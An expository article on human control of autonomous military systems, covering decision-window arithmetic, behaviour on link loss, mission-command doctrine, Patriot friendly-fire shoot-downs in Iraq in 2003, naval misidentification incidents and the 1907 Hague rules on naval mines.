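# Goals, delegated authority and immediate human intervention in autonomous military systems

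## What the machine is for, what it may decide, and when a person can stop it

Autonomous military systems are machines that carry out some part of a military task without a person directing every step. Many are unarmed and patrol warehouses, look for buried explosives or send back pictures of a coastline, but others carry weapons. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets by itself. Navies have had such weapons since about 1980, in the form of automatic guns that shoot at incoming missiles. Newer kinds include drones that search an area for radars or vehicles and dive onto what they find. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, distinguishes autonomous weapons from others by the period after a person deploys them when they can apply force to a target without direct human approval. That period may last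 seconds or many hours, and most of the debate about these systems concerns what people can still do during it.

People want three things at once from an autonomous military system. It should achieve its purpose, the result its commander wants, such as defending a ship or destroying fuel tanks in an area. It needs some latitude, the range of decisions it may make by itself, such as where to look, what counts as a target and when to fire. Commanders, lawyers and the public also expect live intervention, meaning that a person can approve, change or stop the action while it is under way. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) describe a basic tension between these demands. They think it causes problems when time is short, communications are poor and an enemy is trying to make both worse. In other conditions, all three demands can be met. For example, a slow surveillance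 drone can circle over a suspected depot for an hour while its crew debate what they are seeing.

### One gun, three demands

The Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that the U.S. Navy first put on a ship in 1980, shows the conflict plainly. It is the inner layer of a ship's defence, for missiles and aircraft that have got past the other layers. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), a fact file on the gun, it searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and fires on targets by itself, then assesses whether it has destroyed them. Against a missile it fires 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, enough for about 20 seconds. None of this needs artificial intelligence. Schraagen notes in *Bounded Autonomy*, a chapter on human control of military systems, that engineers developed this class of gun in the 1970s with linear programming, a standard optimisation technique. Operators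 switch the gun on and set limits on the speeds and angles of approach that count as a threat. The gun then engages anything that falls within those limits.

If the captain cares most about the purpose, that no missile reaches the hull, the gun should have wide limits and fire as soon as something falls inside them. This leaves the crew less chance to intervene. If the captain insists on live intervention, with an officer confirming each target, the officer's reaction time takes up some of the few seconds available and some missiles will get through. The captain could also narrow the gun's latitude, for example to very fast objects on a collision course. The crew can then worry less about airliners and their own helicopters, but a slow attack drone falls outside the limits.

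The limits are crude. Schraagen notes that these guns will also destroy a friendly target that matches the criteria. The current Phalanx can engage helicopters, drones and fast boats as well as missiles. Those look much more like harmless traffic than a sea-skimming missile does, so giving the gun the same freedom to fire is riskier when it is also used against them.

Schraagen, following the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, warns against settling all this in favour of intervention. If human control required an operator to know the whole situation around the target and be able to call off the attack rapidly, that requirement would rule out close-in guns and whole classes of precision-guided munitions, and might well lead to more civilian deaths. Schraagen would rather locate control earlier, in the limits people set before activation (advance control). Schraagen also quotes the philosopher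 Linda Eggert's reply that people's control before they activate a weapon hardly shows that they need no control afterwards. For a gun that shoots at missiles over open water, Schraagen's argument seems stronger, since the gun aims at objects and a person could not do the job in time. Eggert's point gets stronger as the weapon covers more ground, runs for longer and works closer to people.

### In, on and out of the loop

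The usual vocabulary for human control comes from Human Rights Watch, which in 2012 sorted weapons by a person's place in the "loop" of selecting a target and firing at it. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) uses the same terms in its 2017 survey, *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. With a person in the loop, the weapon engages only on a human command. With a person on the loop, the weapon engages by itself, but someone oversees it and can override it. With a person out of the loop, nobody takes part in the engagement after activation. SIPRI found 154 systems with some form of autonomous targeting. In 50 of them, the software only advised an operator, who decided whether to engage. Another 49 could engage without an operator's decision, and most of those protected ships, ground installations or vehicles against incoming projectiles.

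The term "on the loop" can be misleading, because a veto is useful only if a person can exercise it before the weapon fires. Suppose a gun opens fire four seconds after its radar detects a target, and the officer on watch needs six seconds to read the display and reach for the switch. The officer has a switch and the authority to use it but cannot influence that engagement, and so is out of the loop, whatever the manual calls the arrangement.

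The example has a basis in practice. SIPRI found that crews of such defensive systems use the autonomous mode only when an engagement would be too short for people to respond. This rule makes sense for keeping a ship afloat, but it also means that the weapon fires without approval exactly when its supervisor is least able to object. After one wrong shot, the crew can shut the gun down before it fires again, so the supervisor in effect has a veto only over the next engagement.

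A person who has enough time to intervene may still be unable to decide well. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that passing a decision up to a person achieves nothing if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it, though their paper is about software agents in general, not weapons. People also tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, a habit psychologists call automation bias. Patriot missile batteries had human crews when they shot down friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war, and Bode and Watts (2021) include the Patriot's friendly-fire record among their cases in *Meaning-less Human Control*.

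### The decision window

Whether a veto can arrive in time is a matter of arithmetic. The decision window is the time between the first usable warning and the last moment at which an order can change the outcome. Five things have to fit inside it. The system has to raise the alarm (warning). The alarm has to reach someone with the authority to act (transmission). That person has to grasp what is happening (understanding) and settle what to do about it (decision), and then the order has to travel back and take effect (command). A person can intervene only if

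warning + transmission + understanding + decision + command < decision window

For a ship under missile attack, the window follows from distances and speeds:

decision window = (distance at first sighting − distance at which the missile must be stopped) ÷ missile speed − interceptor flight time

In an invented case, a ship's radar picks up a missile 25 km away, a plausible distance for one that skims the waves and stays below the horizon until late. The crew must stop it at least 5 km from the ship, so it has 20 km to cover, and their interceptor needs 10 seconds to reach that point. At 900 metres per second, the missile covers the 20 km in about 22 seconds, which leaves the crew about 12 seconds to decide. At 300 metres per second, somewhat faster than an airliner, it takes about 67 seconds and leaves them about 57. In 57 seconds an officer can study the track, ask a colleague and perhaps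 try a radio call, but 12 seconds is too short for most of that.

If the alarm takes 2 seconds, transmission 1, understanding 5, decision 3 and command 1, the total is exactly 12 seconds and the officer just makes it. If the officer is instead at a headquarters ashore, on a satellite link that adds a second in each direction, the order comes too late. If four missiles arrive together, the officer has 3 seconds for each. The captain can't comfortably hold back a second interceptor in case the first misses, because another 10 seconds of flight would cut the 12 seconds to about 2. Better sensors would help, but they would have to be much better, because a full minute to decide about a missile travelling at 900 metres per second would require the ship to detect it at 68 km.

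Real crews work with similar figures. In early 2024 the Houthis, a militia that controls part of Yemen, were firing anti-ship ballistic missiles at vessels in the Red Sea. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that such a missile flies at about 3,000 miles an hour and that a destroyer's captain has some 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot it down (Rev, *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*). In the same broadcast Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS Mason, put the first sighting at one to two minutes out. Neither officer explained where the rest of that time goes, but the calculation suggests that the other stages and the interceptor's flight use most of it. Some must go on working out whether the missile is heading for the ship at all. Task & Purpose reported that the crew of another destroyer, the USS Carney,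 had to settle that question within seconds.

The day before the CBS team visited the Mason, another destroyer fired its close-in gun at a cruise missile a mile away. If that missile was flying at 300 metres per second, it was about five seconds from the ship.

The same calculation gives the time available to stop an attack. A drone flying at 50 metres per second takes 40 seconds to reach a fuel depot 2 km away. If an operator notices a bus parked beside the tanks when the drone is at that distance, the order to stop must reach the drone within those 40 seconds, minus the time it needs to pull away.

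### When no order comes

All of this assumes that the order can reach the system. Link loss is the failure of communication between operator and system. It can happen because an enemy jams the radio, a hill or the sea blocks the signal, the system goes out of range, or something breaks. A longer window for intervention does not help if the order never arrives. Hepworth and colleagues add that requiring constant observation and immediate intervention gives an enemy more to attack, since electronic warfare can target the link.

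Designers therefore have to decide in advance what a system does when an expected order doesn't arrive. For example, they have to decide what an armed drone does if it loses radio contact on its way to a fuel depot.

- It can proceed, and attack the depot as planned. The mission survives the jamming, and so does any mistake in it. If refugees have sheltered at the depot since launch, nobody can tell the drone.
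- It can wait, circling until the link comes back. This keeps the choice open while the fuel lasts, but the target may move and enemy gunners get a long look at the drone. Some systems cannot wait at all. For a ship's gun, holding fire means taking the hit.
- It can return to base. Nobody at the depot comes to harm, but anyone with a jammer can now send the drone home, perhaps with an enemy following it back to the launch crew.
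- It can abort, breaking off the attack and coming down somewhere out of the way. That costs the drone, and no person is checking that the place really is out of the way.
- It can disarm itself. This is probably the kindest option for passers-by, provided the mechanism works. It also hands the enemy an intact machine to study, and where the weapon was guarding something, the guard is gone.

Silence from a drone's operator is also ambiguous, because the signal may be jammed, or the operator may be dead or simply content with what the drone is doing. In-the-loop designs require a person to approve each attack, so a jammed weapon does nothing. If the person has only a veto, as in on-the-loop designs, silence counts as consent and a jammed weapon carries on with nobody able to stop it. Losing the link has then removed the person from the loop without any commander choosing that. Mirsky and colleagues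 describe the general problem of an agent that has to choose between acting, asking, waiting and handing over control, while allowing for slow replies and for actions that may already be under way.

### Mission command

Long before armies had robots, they needed subordinates who could act without new orders. They developed mission command, the doctrine under which a commander tells subordinates the intent and lets them choose the method. The U.S. Army's manual on the subject, *ADP 6-0* (2019), traces the idea to Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857. Moltke thought that no plan holds with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force, and that a commander who keeps intervening in person mostly gets in the way. In an American example from April 1864, Ulysses Grant wrote to William Sherman, telling him to break up the Confederate army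 in front of him and get as far into enemy country as he could, but to do it "in your own way".

The commander's intent states the operation's purpose and intended end state, and sets the limits of a subordinate's initiative. Under the Army's rule for lost contact, subordinates who cannot reach their commander must depart from their orders when the situation requires it. If they are unsure whether to ask or act and an opportunity may be lost, they should act, provided they stay within the intent.

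The manual's example is the American airborne assault on Sicily in July 1943, when winds of up to 40 knots scattered paratroopers far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked whatever nearby looked like a German or Italian military target. They cut communications lines and blocked roads, and some defenders reported ten times their actual number. The Army considers this a triumph of initiative, but most people would call it a disaster if armed drones lost contact, scattered across an island and attacked everything nearby that looked military.

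Commanding a person differs from commanding a machine partly because people train together. The Army lists seven principles of mission command: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Several of them rest on years of common schooling and exercises, which teach a commander how a particular captain will read a vague order. With a machine, the commander has to rely on testing instead. Tests can give confidence in how the system behaves under test conditions, but Schraagen doubts that those conditions will match those in battle. In Schraagen's example, a coalition commander must decide whether to use a system that another country built and tested, with only the experts' assurance to rely on.

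Judgement is harder to replace. A paratrooper can accept a surrender, or notice that the building beside the gun position is full of families. SIPRI wrote in 2017 that existing target-recognition software could do neither, apart from one retired sentry robot that could detect raised arms. Software has since become better at naming objects, and Schraagen mentions reports of a drone that can identify dozens of types of military object. But disciplined initiative also requires noticing when an order no longer makes sense, and recognising more vehicles does not give a machine that ability. In *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control*, Bunker (2020) assessed how far armed robots could fit the doctrine. Bunker wrote that machines have no morals or emotions, "nor do they understand honor, integrity or self-sacrifice". The Association of the U.S. Army (AUSA) highlighted that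 line when it published the paper.

Delegating to a machine also changes who is accountable. Under Army doctrine, commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility, and subordinates answer to them for how they use the authority they receive. If a machine replaces the subordinate, the commander still answers for everything, but nobody below does, since a drone cannot be court-martialed. The prospect of a court-martial, along with conscience, is part of what makes a lieutenant refuse an unlawful order.

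Delegating authority to soldiers also has problems. Joint Base Langley-Eustis reported, while the Army was rewriting its manual on mission command, that General Stephen Townsend admitted many in the Army found this approach to delegation "confusing or insincere". Autonomous systems should therefore be compared with how soldiers actually use delegated authority.

Hepworth and colleagues still want to extend the doctrine to machines, under the name "meaningful human command". Bunker had judged that competence and risk acceptance apply to machines, that mutual trust does not, and that the remaining four principles apply only in part. Hepworth and colleagues agree about mutual trust but judge that those four do apply, two of them with a qualification. Their judgement that shared understanding applies is hard to reconcile with their remark that machines' understanding is "neither measured, formalised,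 nor even defined".

Their main support is a fictional example in which a driverless vehicle carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander has told it to put concealment before speed, and to send a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends its message, which fails to get through, and takes the detour. The commander hears about it partway round and approves. Hepworth and colleagues regard this as the initiative one would hope for from a human team. That may be so, but they invented the commander's approval along with the rest of the example. If the commander had refused, the vehicle could have turned round and lost only a few minutes, but a weapon that had used the same freedom might already have fired.

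## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot is a surface-to-air missile system that the U.S. Army first fielded in 1984. In one mode, it fires without waiting for a person's approval. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three aircrew. Between the two shoot-downs, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired at its radar.

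### What the crew sees and can stop

A battery has a radar, several launchers and an engagement control station, which is a cabin on a truck where two soldiers sit side by side at radar screens. Riggs (2004) travelled with a Patriot battalion and described the soldiers' work in *Blue On Blue*, a report for a Dallas television station. The assistant in the left seat uses a joystick to "hook" an object on the screen and start identifying it. The tactical control officer in the right seat decides what to do about it. A battalion command post coordinates several batteries.

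The computer first classifies an object by comparing its speed, height and angle of descent with stored missile profiles. The battery also sends a radio challenge, called Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. If an object matches a missile profile and does not answer, the crew see a missile symbol. If the computer classifies the object as a ballistic missile, the screen also shows a launch point and a predicted impact point. To check whether the object is moving as fast as a missile, the crew have to call up a separate page of data.

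John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that what happens next depends on the mode. The crew is in the loop in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it is on the loop and has only a veto. In either mode, the crew can still abort the interceptor in flight.

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are easier to make, and the Army's first guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi Scud missiles came in too fast for crews to approve each step. Hawley thinks the Army was far too pleased with the result. His main complaint about the design is that automatic mode is nearly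 all-or-nothing, and soldiers have few chances to influence an engagement once it has begun.

### The Tornado and the F-16

At 2.48 a.m. on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery was guarding ground troops against ballistic missiles, but its rules also let it fire in self-defence. According to *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, the battery crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, got no answer and fired. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, three minutes passed between classification and the jet's destruction.

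The stored profile of an anti-radiation missile was much too broad. It was based on the many types available worldwide, and a jet beginning its descent fit the profile. The inquiry thought it should have been based on the known threat from Iraq.

Coalition aircraft used an encrypted IFF code (Mode 4) and an unencrypted one (Mode 1), and either could have revealed the mistake. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the Tornado did not reply. Its transponder had probably lost power, a fault that the cockpit might not display. Ground crew had tested the transponder before engine start, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it replied to any challenge during the flight. The battery couldn't fall back on Mode 1 because nobody had loaded the codes.

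The crew's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The Tornado was one of a pair, and The Cove notes that the other jet's IFF worked. The inquiry considered that a crew who could see the wider air picture would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

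According to the British account, the crew fired the missile themselves and had a minute to decide whether to do so. Waiting would probably have saved the jet, since the inquiry concluded that its changing flight path would have led to a new classification. But the crew believed that a missile was about to hit them, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. American Forces Press Service reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) that U.S. Central Command found no negligence and decided that the crew had followed their rules in "perceived self-defense".

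The next day, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. This time it was the pilot who had little time and a misleading warning. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, adds that Patriot radars locked on to friendly aircraft so often that pilots feared flying near them. A pilot who expects this might hesitate before shooting back, which could be fatal if the battery is an enemy's.

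### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. Hawley writes that batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby to allow this check. The system could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

Just after midnight on 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala, returning to their carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's account of what followed. One battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion command post, which also classified it as a missile. Seconds later, another battery, nearer the front, also saw a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. The command post then ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the jet's pilot, Lieutenant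 Nathan White.

In Hawley's account, the officer in charge at the command post said "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare, not to launch. The officer either did not know or had forgotten that the battery was in automatic mode, in which the system would fire once it had a ready launcher and a missile track. The standby rule had restored human control over each shot, but only if everyone remembered that an order to make launchers ready was now in effect an order to fire. The track's speed was on a page that a soldier could open, but Riggs's sources said that the missiles launched before anyone could do so.

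Unlike the battery that shot down the Tornado, this battery was in contact with its headquarters, and the contact made things worse. Central Command found that the matching reports left operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The reports may not have been independent. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference, and *Machine Failing* explains that Patriot radars close together, following the same aircraft, could produce false ballistic tracks. If that happened here, a second radar's agreement was weak evidence of a missile, because the radars were jointly producing the false track. IFF could not have exposed the error either, since a false track has no transponder. Hawley believes that the interceptor's seeker looked for the missile, found none and picked up the jet.

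Central Command's summary did not explain the original error, and Riggs reported that none of the battalion's data recorders were working, so some details may never be settled. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to stop the engagement after launch, but Central Command told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

Two other episodes in Riggs's report went better. About 100 miles to the south, another battery's display showed White's companion as a ballistic missile, and the battery had orders to launch. It was further from the supposed danger and had more time, so its officers studied the flight data and held fire. The next day, the display at the battery that had killed White showed fifteen missiles at once, and the battery lost contact with the command post. Its officers had authority to fire in that situation, but they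 no longer trusted the display and did nothing. Riggs's sources believed the fifteen missiles were friendly aircraft.

### A system built for a different sky

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and rated its missile defence a substantial success, but criticised how it dealt with aircraft. Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence systems shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". The operating protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The Board thought this design would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

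Software can deserve a good reputation and still be dangerous to trust. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. But Hawley counts only eleven Patriot engagements, so 18 per cent of them hit friendly aircraft. The missile symbol was even less reliable. Riggs reported hundreds of false missile tracks during the war, while Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* gives fifteen real Iraqi missiles, of which Patriots destroyed nine and left six alone because of where they were going to land. If there were only 200 false tracks, and each track and each missile appeared once, more than nine in ten missile symbols were wrong.

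The Board recommended more operator oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also called for safe corridors for returning aircraft, which would help without requiring a crew to act in the last minute.

### Why supervisors lose the ability to overrule

Hawley is less hopeful about oversight. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defence, asked the Army's researchers how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are very poor at this job and the automation makes them worse at it.

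When a machine takes over the work, its operators do less and monitor more, and few people can watch closely for hours while nothing happens. Each uneventful shift also makes the system look more reliable, so they check it less. They stop tracking for themselves what is in the sky, so they notice anything odd late and need time they don't have to work out what is happening. Over months they also lose skill, because the computer handles the ordinary engagements on which they would have practised.

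Training could replace some of that practice, but the cases that call for a person are unusual and hard to simulate. In Kuwait, Riggs saw that the trainer from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, could not reproduce the false tracks for practice. The Army had made matters worse after 1991 by cutting training and putting less experienced soldiers in the crews. It drilled them in fixed procedures and moved them to other jobs before they became experts. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whichever mode it is set to.

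Hawley had warned the Army of all this in a 1992 working paper, so the account is more than hindsight. It still rests on long experience with one weapon and on other people's research, and the false tracks complicate it. If there were hundreds of false tracks and Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, crews must have let nearly all of the tracks pass. They may have learned what the usual ones looked like. According to Riggs's sources, the track that led to White's death did not resemble any false track the crew had seen. Hawley's argument fits this pattern well enough, since it predicts trouble with unfamiliar errors, but the pattern also means that supervisors were doing some good.

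*Machine Failing* puts more of the blame on how the Army buys software. Contractors settled the design early, and soldiers tried it late, when changes cost too much. In an interview for the study, Hawley recalled that one early Patriot interface was so sensitive that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings". The Army fielded it anyway, and better training would not have done much to fix the problem.

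The Army made changes after 2003. *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (U.S. Army, 2004) lists satellite radios for battalion command posts and better identification software. According to Hawley, trainees now learn to question a classification, but courses are not much longer, and the same kinds of mistake still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

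### Friendly fire and misread screens at sea

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. *Machine Failing* recounts that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported it descending towards them like an attacking fighter. The decision to fire came four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar. The display gave its height but not whether it was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare readings in their heads or on scratch pads. In the 1970s an engineer with combat experience had fought unsuccessfully for an indicator that would show this. Another possible cause is that Aegis had given the airliner a new track number and assigned the old one to a Navy aircraft that was landing, so a query about the old number returned the wrong aircraft's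 data.

The Navy's investigation of a more recent case reads much like the British inquiry into the Tornado. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, guarding the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, fired at two of the carrier's own F/A-18s after mistaking them for Houthi cruise missiles. One crew ejected before a missile hit their jet, and the other missile passed a plane-length or two behind its target. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), Link 16, the data network between ships and aircraft, had been down for about three hours that evening. Observers on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets were labeled "unknown". TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the ship's IFF was not working and that the sailors on watch did not know it.

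A voice then came over the radio: "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire. The ship had fired a second missile and targeted a third jet, though it did not fire at that one. People across the strike group had begun to suspect that the jets were friendly, so the delay was in turning that suspicion into an order. TWZ reports that calls to cease fire also went unheard or ignored.

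The investigators were harder on the person in charge than Central Command had been in 2003. They concluded that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong given "the totality of information available", but accepted that earlier failures had left the captain with a poor grasp of the situation. The captain lost the command in January 2025. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also attributes the mistake to too little joint training and a "lack of forceful backup", meaning nobody on the cruiser challenged the mistake firmly enough. The cruiser had sailed with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The IFF fault also affected other ships, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis.

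Friendly fire has also hit three F-15s in Kuwait. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* considers a Kuwaiti fighter and a Patriot battery as possible sources, but questions why a Patriot would confuse an F-15 with a ballistic missile, since the two look so different to its sensors. That is a fair reason to doubt that a Patriot was responsible, but a battery did mistake an F/A-18 for a ballistic missile in 2003, and that would have seemed just as hard to explain at the time.

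### Would slower batteries have cost lives?

Defenders of fast, automatic engagement can cite the interception of all nine ballistic missiles. The U.S. Army says that stopping them undoubtedly saved many lives, and Riggs reported that the first interception protected an assembly area with 4,000 soldiers. An Iraqi missile could fly at up to three times the speed of sound, roughly a kilometre a second, so a ten-second check could let it come about ten kilometres closer. Despite his criticism, Hawley agrees that people cannot approve each step in defending against ballistic missiles, and that a crew who distrust the automation could lose to a mass attack.

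Holding fire can kill, but slow approval of targets was not the reported cause in either of the following attacks. In 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors, and the ship never fired. Norsk Luftvern's *Blue-on-Blue Air Defence Coordination Challenges* (2026) reports that the ship's fire-control radar was on standby and its Phalanx gun was not switched on. The Scud that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in 1991 got past a Patriot because of a timing error in the software, according to *Machine Failing*, so a faster crew would not have helped.

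The argument for speed is weak in the Tornado's case. The Patriot crew were defending themselves against a supposed anti-radiation missile, not protecting troops from a ballistic missile, and a short delay would probably have cleared up the mistake. Waiting would have been risky if the missile had been real, but the Board lists only ballistic missiles as Patriot's real targets, and the only anti-radiation missile recorded as hitting a Patriot battery that month came from the American F-16.

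White's death is harder to judge. The forward battery's crew believed they had seconds left, and if the missile had been real, pausing might have killed them and the soldiers around them. Checking the speed data might not have saved White, because a false ballistic track could also have shown a false speed. The crew of the battery 100 miles back had time to check and did. A rule that made every battery wait would therefore have been reckless, but letting batteries with time to spare fire just as fast gained nothing.

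It is also unclear how much the speed helped even against real missiles. *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003) points out that the Iraqi missiles were slower and easier targets than Scuds, and that Patriots could not handle low-flying cruise missiles. The Board replied that the Iraqi missiles were still fairly demanding targets because they had a short range and had to be hit at high altitude in case they carried chemical warheads. No published figure shows how many of the nine would have got through if crews had taken another five or ten seconds.

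After White's death, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved each shot. Hawley thinks this effectively removed Patriot from the war, because approval would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at defended areas, so nobody learned whether approval would have come in time. In 2017 Hawley reported that similar restrictions were still in force.

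## Sea mines and underwater vehicles beyond radio contact

A Patriot crew could abort an interceptor in flight, although nobody did so in time. Navies usually cannot stop a mine or an uncrewed submarine once it is under water and out of range. Radio hardly works under water, sound travels slowly, and some of these weapons wait for weeks without contact. Navies have accepted this lack of control for more than a century, and in 1907 governments agreed on what a mine or torpedo must do once its owner has lost control of it.

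### What gets through seawater

Seawater conducts electricity, so a radio wave that enters it drives currents in the water and quickly loses its energy to them. Engineers describe the loss by the skin depth, the distance over which the wave fades to about 37 per cent of its strength. Omeke, Abubakar and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things*, give seawater's typical conductivity as 4 siemens per metre. For water like that,

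skin depth in metres ≈ 250 ÷ √(frequency in hertz)

At 1 megahertz, in the AM radio band, the skin depth is 25 centimetres. At a depth of 2.5 metres, or ten skin depths, the wave has about 1/22,000 of its strength at the surface. At 10 hertz the skin depth is about 80 metres, and signals can reach a submerged vehicle thousands of kilometres from the transmitter, but they require enormous antennas and carry only bits per minute. A headquarters could send a prearranged code meaning "surface and call in", but the vehicle has no room for the antenna it would need to reply.

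Light works better over very short distances. Omeke and colleagues report optical links that carry more than a gigabit per second over 100 metres in ideal conditions, but in ordinary ocean water the beam fades within 10 to 20 metres.

The remaining option is sound, which travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second. Water absorbs high frequencies faster than low ones, so long-range links must use low frequencies, which carry less data. Published limits vary. *A Survey on Sensor-based Planning and Control for Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (2026) gives a maximum range of 20 km, while *Hierarchical Edge Computing in SAGSIN* (2026) gives tens of kilometres at 1 to 10 kilobits per second. *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024) puts the range of low-frequency links at tens or even hundreds of kilometres, but only at tens to hundreds of bits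 per second. Conditions probably explain some of the difference, since echoes from the surface and seabed distort the signal, and noise from passing ships and snapping shrimp can mask it.

Suppose a vehicle armed with torpedoes finds a possible target 60 km from its operator's ship. Its report takes 40 seconds to arrive, and the operator's reply takes another 40. If the vehicle fires as it reports, a 50-knot torpedo covers about 2 km in those 80 seconds. It will reach any target closer than that before an order to stop can arrive, even if the operator decides instantly and the vehicle can still steer the torpedo.

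The vehicle could instead wait for approval before it fires. A submarine moving at 10 knots travels only about 400 metres during the 80-second delay, so the delay alone doesn't rule out human approval. The data rate is a bigger obstacle. At 100 bits per second, a 20-kilobyte image takes about 27 minutes to send. The operator would instead receive a few words, such as the type of target and its bearing, and have little way to check them, which is not much better than seeing a missile symbol on a Patriot screen. Requesting approval also makes a noise that an enemy can hear, so the commander of a covert mission might well forbid it.

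Beyond acoustic range, an underwater vehicle has to surface to use a radio, or find a buoy that can relay its messages to a satellite. Contact is then scheduled, and silence between contacts is normal.

### The Hague rules of 1907

During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, navies laid thousands of mines around Russia's eastern ports, and these damaged merchant shipping during and after the war. Chatham House's *International Law Applicable to Naval Mines* (2014), a summary of a workshop for legal experts, recounts that the dominant naval powers then wanted a ban, especially on unanchored mines. Emerging naval powers wanted to keep mines for blockades and for hampering pursuers. The compromise was Hague Convention VIII, which is still the only treaty on naval mines. It covers torpedoes and automatic contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them.

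Article I of the treaty, whose text the U.S. State Department publishes, contains three rules:

- An unanchored mine must become harmless within an hour of the moment when the person who laid it "ceases to control" it.
- An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring.
- A torpedo must become harmless when it has missed its target.

In effect, these rules require a weapon that has escaped its user's control to disarm without waiting for a message. A clock can disarm a drifting mine, and a switch that trips when the cable goes slack could disarm an anchored one. An enemy cannot jam either device. Self-deactivation of this kind reappears in the current draft rules on autonomous weapons.

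The hour allowed for unanchored mines was a concession to the military. According to Chatham House, it let a fleeing warship drop mines behind it and get away, after which the mines had to become harmless. An anchored mine has no time limit and can remain armed for months with nobody near it, provided it stays where its owner put it. In effect, the negotiators accepted a mine's known position as a substitute for human control.

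The state that anchors a mine knows where it is, but sailors on other ships may not. Article III therefore requires "every possible precaution" for peaceful shipping. States must do their utmost to make anchored mines harmless within a limited time, and if they stop watching a minefield, they must announce the danger zone. Under Article V, they must also do their utmost to remove their mines when the war ends.

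The treaty has large gaps. States need to announce a danger zone only "as soon as military exigencies permit", which leaves the timing to the side that laid the mines. Article II forbids mining an enemy's coast only when the sole object is to intercept commercial ships. States whose mines could not yet disarm themselves promised to convert them "as soon as possible", but the treaty set no deadline. It also applies only when every belligerent is a party to it, a condition that no war since 1907 has strictly met.

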